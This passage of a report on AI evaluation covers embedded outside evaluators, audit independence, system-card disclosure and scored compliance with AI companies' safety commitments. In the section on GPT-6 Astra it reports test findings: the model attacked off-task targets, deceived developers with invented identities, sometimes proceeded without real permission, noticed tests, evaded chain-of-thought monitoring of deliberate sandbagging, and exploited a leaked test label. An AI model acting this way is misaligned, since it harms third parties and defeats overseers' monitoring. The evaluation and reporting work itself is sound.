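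Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is new to the role, so Anthropic's approval right could apply to it. The terms of its access and reporting were still under discussion in October, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced since then that work has begun.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Of the four, Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms.

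Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms, under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

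Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused, but not that the system was off.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and list those OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally,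 but it cannot publish results about such models, so the public won't learn from Transluce whether the internal model is more deceptive than the released ones. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including those results.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this study is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

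Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and critics say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read Slack, where employees message one another, and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If Apollo's team hears from someone OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

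That restriction matters more because of a dispute over dismissals at OpenAI. The company had recently fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said, either to CNBC for *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) or publicly, that they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an employee with a concern might now hesitate to approach an outside evaluator.

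Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much say over who investigates and what they see. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support most of the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027. The November agreements improve on testing a model from outside for a few weeks, but they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

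### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The White House Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to check each company's controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep this promise even if one assessment was much less rigorous than the other. An auditor might check controls that it had helped to design, or accept a narrow scope, and customers might then mistake the limited result for a general endorsement.

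Avani Desai recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. She has a commercial interest in these requirements because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, also calls for rules and openly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Strict entry requirements could benefit established audit firms at the expense of small research groups such as METR. Desai concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

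Their interest is a reason to question the remedy more than the diagnosis, which anyone can check against the one-page text. *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis in the National Law Review, also finds no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Defining independence would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators, a question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC. He said they needed a viable business model.

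Anthropic's choice of Faculty shows why the definition matters. Nothing in the Accord would disqualify Faculty, although Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. In September a group of evaluators published minimum conditions for embedded work, one of which is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. More than 200 researchers signed their letter. The evaluators could compete with Accenture for such work, so they have an interest too, but auditors in other fields face similar concerns about clients who also buy other services.

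ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Zvi objects that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second assessment by METR, which would test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, is probably the closest match to the Accord's third layer. As of November, OpenAI and METR had agreed to it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

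## Do the documents released with a model say who tested it and what they found?

Anyone who wants to know how a company tested its model will probably start with the system card, which the company writes itself. UK AISI and evaluators such as METR publish their own reports on only some models, sometimes weeks after release. System cards vary a great deal between companies. In spring 2025, Google released a leading model without a card, and the card it published later did not mention outside testers. In September 2026, OpenAI published a card on release day that named five outside testers and included several unfavorable findings about the model.

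### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". According to Fortune (2025), the company called it the most capable Gemini model yet and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but released no safety report with it. The table shows what Google disclosed afterwards, based on reporting by TIME and a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI. The PauseAI document is partisan, but its dates match TIME's and it links to archived copies of the model cards.

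| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Nothing about safety testing |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had run safety tests but had not published a card because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about UK AISI |
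| 16 April | An eight-page model card with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testing |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with details of specific evaluations and a mention of "third-party external testers", without names |
| 29 August | Google told TIME that UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, UK AISI only after the March release |

Google published the first model card 22 days after releasing the model, and the first detailed results after 34 days. It took 157 days to name any testers, when it named them to a journalist. PauseAI notes that the technical reports Google published between April and June did not name them.

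Early users would have had reason to want the results, since Google concluded in the 28 April update that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi described experimental releases as limited ones, meant to collect feedback before a production launch.

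On 29 August a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has 63 signatories, although TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 at the time. They include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs and peers. The letter objects to the missing report in March, the "minimal" card a month later and Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government bodies had taken part. The signatories asked Google to:

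- treat any model the public can use as deployed;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- identify the government agencies and third parties that test each model, with the exact dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that "as part of our development process" its models undergo checks by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that UK AISI received the model only after its March release. The spokesperson's statement might still be accurate, because Google kept developing the model after March, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before that release. TIME does not report when the other three testers had access.

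PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was also worried about other companies, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. So the letter is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

### Did Google break its promises?

The Seoul commitments do not define "deploying" and make no exception for experimental releases. Google's own benchmark claims place Gemini 2.5 Pro within the commitments' definition of frontier AI. Companies also promised to assess risks across a model's lifecycle, so the commitments would have covered even a small trial. The signatories were right that the "experimental" label did not exempt Google.

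Showing that Google broke a particular clause is harder. Clause I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment, which Doshi said Google had done, but it doesn't require the company to publish the assessment by then. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this clause. Under the same clause, companies are to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google may not have needed UK AISI's results before release. Clause VII, on public transparency, sets no deadline, so a 34-day delay does not clearly breach it.

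The main accusation, made by PauseAI, is that Google "explicitly violated" clause VIII, which commits companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks. The phrase "third-party external testers" confirms that outsiders took part but hardly explains how. Readers could not tell from the card whether a government was involved, though governments are the clause's first example of an outsider. However, the clause does not require names, and Google could argue that one general description of its outside testing was enough.

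The accusation is plausible, but the word "explicitly" overstates it. Requiring names and exact dates for every release, as the letter demands, would fill a gap in the Seoul text.

The signatories might have had a stronger case under the July 2023 White House commitments, which Fortune had cited in April but the letter does not mention. Those commitments include a public report on each significant new release, and the White House had in mind a model like Google's, which led benchmarks and was free for anyone to use. The White House commitments also set no deadline, but Google's users had the model for more than a month without detailed test results.

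### Other late reports in 2025

OpenAI and xAI have also released systems without a safety report at launch. OpenAI released deep research, an online research tool, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported at the end of August that the company had yet to publish a safety report for it. xAI had promised a model card in its own framework, and TIME's article includes no explanation from the company.

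OpenAI and Google both defended their late reports by saying that they had already done the tests. Outsiders could not check this at the time. A company that publishes its report with the model must at least have finished the tests described in it, but if the report comes three weeks later, the company may have done some of the testing during those weeks. Readers would need the dates of the tests to know.

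Despite the delays, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American testing bodies, Hersey (2025) reported in September in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. OpenAI concludes in the card that Astra reaches the company's Critical threshold for hacking and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, but not its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

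Most of the tests are OpenAI's own. The table shows what the card discloses about outside testers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for comparison.

| Tester | Terms disclosed | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Simulated environments; limited time for the tests of monitoring | Astra attacked targets outside its task, and has abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Near-final version for three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol |
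| SecureBio | Pre-release versions, one without trained refusals, and two versions with safeguards | Highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test; safeguards refused 82.9% of requests they should refuse |
| Irregular | Closed environments without internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol |
| Gray Swan | Version with safeguards on; up to 15 attempts per scenario | Hidden instructions misled Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol |
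| Four unnamed private organisations | Test access that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

UK AISI's test of Astra's behaviour produced the most worrying result. The institute designed it after models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, in a setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action Astra took, so it could not affect any real system.

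Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%). It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions to win their trust. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 samples.

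In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. UK AISI did not know how much this influenced Astra's actions and was running further experiments.

One of OpenAI's own tests gave a much more reassuring result. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but unauthorised target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted services and could not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. UK AISI's result shows that the warning was justified, and readers who had seen only OpenAI's test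 would have had a much better impression of the model.

Apollo measured a very low rate of falsification in Astra, 0.17%, but in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo also had only three days with the model, whereas METR had four weeks with GPT-5. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI included this caveat in the card even though it weakens a favourable result. Apollo lacked access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

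Both the company and UK AISI reported results that raise concerns about monitoring Astra. UK AISI found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could make it harder to detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it said some of the maths problems might have been in the training data.

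OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

### Where the Astra card falls short

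The order in which OpenAI presents its findings matters because few customers will read the whole document. In the seven-point overview at the start, OpenAI admits that Astra has become harder to monitor and states that it is better aligned than Sol. UK AISI, a government institute, watched the model attack outside targets, but this finding about supply-chain attacks appears only in the detailed section on alignment, so someone who read only the overview would miss it.

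OpenAI did not name the four private organisations that tried to break Astra's safeguards. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do something OpenAI's policies are meant to block, and OpenAI then judged its severity by how much of the model's ability it preserved. The organisations' result therefore does not rule out that they got past a safeguard. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place.

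The card gives no calendar dates for the outside tests. It describes new safeguards at length, including a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour while customers use Astra, but does not link any of them to a particular outside tester's finding. Readers therefore cannot tell what, if anything, OpenAI changed because of UK AISI's findings.

The main body of the card also mentions no testing by the US government. OpenAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the centre may well have tested Astra, and security agencies may have assessed it under the executive order of June 2026. Readers cannot tell from the card alone whether the government tested the model.

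A card can also change after release, and OpenAI lists the changes to this one in a dated log at the top. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of limitations in the alignment section and removed a chart it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. Readers still need an archived copy to see exactly what OpenAI removed, like those PauseAI kept of the Gemini cards.

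### Google in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

The next table compares the two Gemini 2.5 Pro cards with the Astra card.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published on release day | No, 22 days late | No, 34 days late | Yes |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned, not named | Five named, four unnamed |
| Government testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | UK AISI |
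| Terms of outside tests | None | No substantive detail, according to the open letter | Versions, safeguards and some time limits, but no dates |
| Findings | Brief section on safety tests | Details of specific evaluations, including "significant" gains in hacking | Detailed results, many of them unfavourable |

The difference is large, but the cards come from different companies as well as different years, so it doesn't show that Google's cards have improved. OpenAI's card shows that a company can publish detailed findings from a government tester on release day. But until UK AISI published its own report 25 days later, the card was the public's main source for the institute's findings, and readers had to trust OpenAI's selection of them.

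Anthropic also dates its recent cards to the day of release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. Transformer noted that Anthropic's documents for mid-2026 models list weaknesses that UK AISI found.

Anthropic often reaches its conclusions by comparing a new model with an earlier one. It judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the conclusion depends on the earlier assessment being sound, so a reader who wants to check it also needs the Fable 5 card.

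OpenAI handles smaller models in a similar way. When it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it added their test results to the Astra card as an appendix. It did not test Luna separately for the Critical level in biology, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. The July 2023 commitments probably did not require OpenAI to report on Luna.

### How to judge a reported result

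Even a detailed card can mislead a reader who looks only at the scores. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the task was, which version of the model was tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and how people do on the same task. OpenAI gives most of these details for the virology test in the Astra card, for example.

The test has 322 questions from SecureBio about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so it is much harder to guess correctly than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

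Astra scored 55.78% on the test, two and a half times the average of 22.1% among the 36 virology experts who took it for SecureBio. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, as the level that suggests a High capability. Without the experts' scores for comparison, a reader might think that 55.78% means the model is not very good at virology.

The score still depends on what the company does with refusals. OpenAI's safety training makes Astra decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal is not a correct answer. If OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability, the score rises from 55.78% to 63.11%. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7.33% of the questions. A third method is to leave the refusals out:

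55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%.

SecureBio uses the third method and reported 57.8% on what appears to be the same test. The remaining gap of about two points could come from a different model version or set-up. None of the figures is wrong, but a reader who compared one company's 55.78% with another's 63.11% could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in ability.

On another biology test, whether Astra exceeds OpenAI's threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and the threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals and incomplete safe answers counted as successes. If the card had reported only the first figure, Astra would have appeared well below the threshold. It got 38 questions right, declined or avoided 16, and got 6 wrong, so it was right on 86%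 of the 44 it properly answered.

OpenAI publishes both figures and uses the adjusted one. It found Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, and treats the model as High in biology. But the thresholds are a matter of judgement. OpenAI set those for the new Critical-level tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. On one of these tests, which involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

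Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. For tests of dangerous biological design, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so they could score differently on the same test.

The number of attempts can make the same model look safe or dangerous. Suppose an attack on a model works once in every 100 tries. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 15 of them has this chance of at least one success:

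1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%.

A company could truthfully report either 1% or 14%. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra is an estimate for 15 attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would face than a single-attempt rate is.

More attempts also raise scores on tests of ability. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser vulnerabilities that CAISI also used, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each vulnerability and credited everything it achieved in any attempt. Astra scored 100%. The best score in CAISI's July report was 57.2%, for Claude Mythos Preview, but the two scores are comparable only if both institutions used the same number of attempts and the same scoring. OpenAI had adjusted its scoring since the previous card, which slightly raised the results.

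The 100% score may also be too high because the vulnerabilities are public, and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws, which is stronger evidence of hacking ability than the perfect score.

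OpenAI retired a test on protein binding after reading the models' transcripts and finding a flaw in the test that scores alone would not have shown. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target and was not supposed to know that only one would. Some interim versions worked out that there was only one because the label of a setting in the test environment included the words "single_true".

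A small error in describing test conditions can also change how readers interpret a score. Six days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". If a model is limited to a million tokens, readers can reasonably suspect that it would have done better with more, as Mythos Preview did in UK AISI's hacking tests. An unlimited budget rules out that explanation for a low score.

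## How well have companies kept these promises when someone scored them?

A system card shows what one company disclosed about one model. To find out whether companies in general keep their promises, researchers have to ask the same questions about many companies. The SaferAI study did this for the wording of safety frameworks. Other researchers have tried to score what companies do, but they rely heavily on what the companies say about themselves.

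### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The researchers turned the eight clauses into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the text. The clause on public reports became seven questions about whether the company reports its model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

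A company got a point if the researchers found enough public evidence from the company itself, and nothing if they didn't. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and used only evidence gathered by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest. Ambiguous wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

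The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The table gives the results for the three commitments closest to testing and disclosure. It also includes the commitment to secure model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run the model.

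| Commitment | Questions | Average | Highest score | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic, 100% | None |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% | None |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% | 6 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, 67% | 11 |

The 64% score for public reporting overstates how open companies were about testing. All 16 got the point for reporting capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, and 15 got the point for listing inappropriate uses. Only five got the point for safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Clause 6 also calls for information about adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got the points for both.

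A company's total score can also hide this difference. IBM scored 86% on public reporting and OpenAI 71%, although IBM got no points for safety evaluations. The two points OpenAI lost were for not reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

Eight companies showed that they had used outside testers for red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments.

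The paper gives the average score for model weights as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, since the average is 17% if Palantir scored 0% and 22.9% if it scored 100%. The 17% figure fits the text, which lists Palantir among the 11 companies with 0% and states that no company got full marks.

The gap between 64% and 17% doesn't prove that companies are better at reporting than at security. They had promised to publish reports but not to disclose how they protect their weights, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security criteria, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

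Companies have less excuse for the 35% score on red-teaming. The researchers treat clause 6 as the only commitment that required publication, but in clause 1 companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing about how still broke part of that promise.

### How Google scored 75% on information sharing

The commitment on information sharing shows how the scoring works, and how much can depend on a single judgement. It has four questions:

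| Question | Google's score | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 1 | 9 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with a government? | 0 | 2 of 16 |
| Does it belong to a forum for safety standards and practices? | 1 | 16 of 16 |
| Does such a forum share information about risks? | 1 | 7 of 16 |

Google's score is therefore 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

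All 16 companies got the third point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. The researchers awarded the fourth point largely for membership in the Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped to found. Google therefore probably earned two of its three points by belonging to these organisations, without having to show what it had told them.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with a government. They earned it through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google had no such agreement at the time. The researchers could not count Google DeepMind's reported cooperation with the British institute because they excluded press reports.

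By the same reasoning, Google's May 2026 agreement with CAISI would probably earn it the missing point, raising its score on this commitment to 100% and its overall score from 77% to 80%. Google would get the point for announcing the agreement, without publishing its terms.

Companies sometimes judge themselves more generously than outside scorers do. Meta said it had fulfilled this commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for that material under public reporting but not under this commitment, for which they required information that wasn't already public.

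### Outside testing in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The index does not grade outside testing separately, but the institute published the evidence it gave the experts.

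One indicator is whether independent experts check the company's own safety evaluations. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". Another is whether outsiders test the model itself before release. Four of the nine companies had named such testers:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Control over publication | Tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Testers can publish after company review | Not specified |
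| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI | Results from before release need approval | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google writes the summary and has the final say | Not specified |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Not specified | Yes |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI said that some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI for certain tests, prefer to keep their full findings private, so a missing result is not always the company's choice.

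Of the other five companies, Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no outside testing. The institute found no public mention of outside testing at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, and xAI's model card did not specify any.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and the other four companies failed. Three of the six indicators in this area are about things other than outside testing, such as how the company runs its own dangerous-capability tests.

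The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had completed the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. The remaining three companies are Chinese, and China is not in the G7. In a separate survey, the institute asked companies whether they must notify outside authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds their threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it has no written requirement to notify anyone, which confirms what Stelling and colleagues had concluded from its framework.

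The index gives a trend only for overall grades. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta rose, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same, while Mistral was new. The overall grades also reflect matters such as military use and harm to chatbot users, so they don't show whether companies have become less open about testing. A more direct sign is that xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

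### Progress on the Seoul commitments

The index also records that, as of June 2026, seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven had published a safety framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai) had not.

This check covers fewer than half of the 16 original signatories and leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, among others. It assesses only whether a company has a framework and how far the company has put it into practice. Clause VIII, on involving outsiders, has no entry of its own, though the evidence on outside testing partly covers it.

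Companies supply most of the information about implementation, and the index does not always report it consistently. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it had fully implemented its framework, but the experts' grading sheet lists the framework as "implementation in progress".

Other trackers cover related subjects. SaferAI last updated its ratings of frameworks in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, which cover how companies try to prevent catastrophic risks and what they claim about safety. He last updated the sites in September 2025, so neither covers models released in 2026.

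### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues give companies no credit for work they don't disclose. If a company had staff and outside experts attack its model in every area listed in the White House commitments but published none of this, it would get zero on all three red-teaming questions and lose 10 percentage points overall, the same as a company that never tested its model.

A score of zero is weak evidence that a company did nothing. IBM, for example, got the point for reporting on adversarial testing but no points for internal or external red-teaming. The questions have different criteria, so the difference may not be a mistake, but it would be odd to conclude from the zeros that IBM had done no adversarial testing.

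The AI Safety Index has the same problem. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had said nothing publicly about whether they had. All four received failing grades for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that official statements are true, so a company could gain credit by exaggerating.

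Disclosing more can even count against a company. The institute criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after broad internal use, and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests finished, and neither received that recommendation. The institute also wrote that only OpenAI had disclosed this timing, although the institute's grading sheet records Meta's answer.

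Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. They defend their method by arguing that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own publications also lets each company raise its score by publishing more. They want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had complied. For instance, companies could publish a report six months after signing, describing what they did under each commitment. The researchers see a useful model in Anthropic's web page matching its actions to its commitments, though they don't endorse every claim on it.

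This is a good answer for future commitments, but a score of zero from 2024 still doesn't show that a company did nothing. It also works better for some promises than for others. A company can easily say which outside body tested its model and when, but a full account of its security could create a risk. The proposed report could also show what a company changed after signing, which the present scores cannot. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already matched the commitments better.

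Support for checkable commitments extends beyond American researchers. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, calls for coordinated verification so that people can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. It scores the readiness of 24 countries, not the conduct of companies.

A survey can bring out some of the facts that a company left out of its documents. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that its model card had not mentioned them. But only five of the nine companies replied to the survey, and nobody outside the companies could verify their answers.

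The problem largely disappears if the aim is to measure openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use. It began in October 2023 and inspired Wang and colleagues' method. A company that says nothing deserves a low score for transparency, whatever it does in private. But the index uses its own list of indicators, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise.

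### Where the scores disagree

Four companies appear both in the study of the White House commitments and in the AI Safety Index:

| Company | Public reporting, Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Red-teaming, Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Risk assessment, AI Safety Index, June 2026 | Information sharing, AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | C+ | B+ |
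| Google | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 | D+ | D+ |

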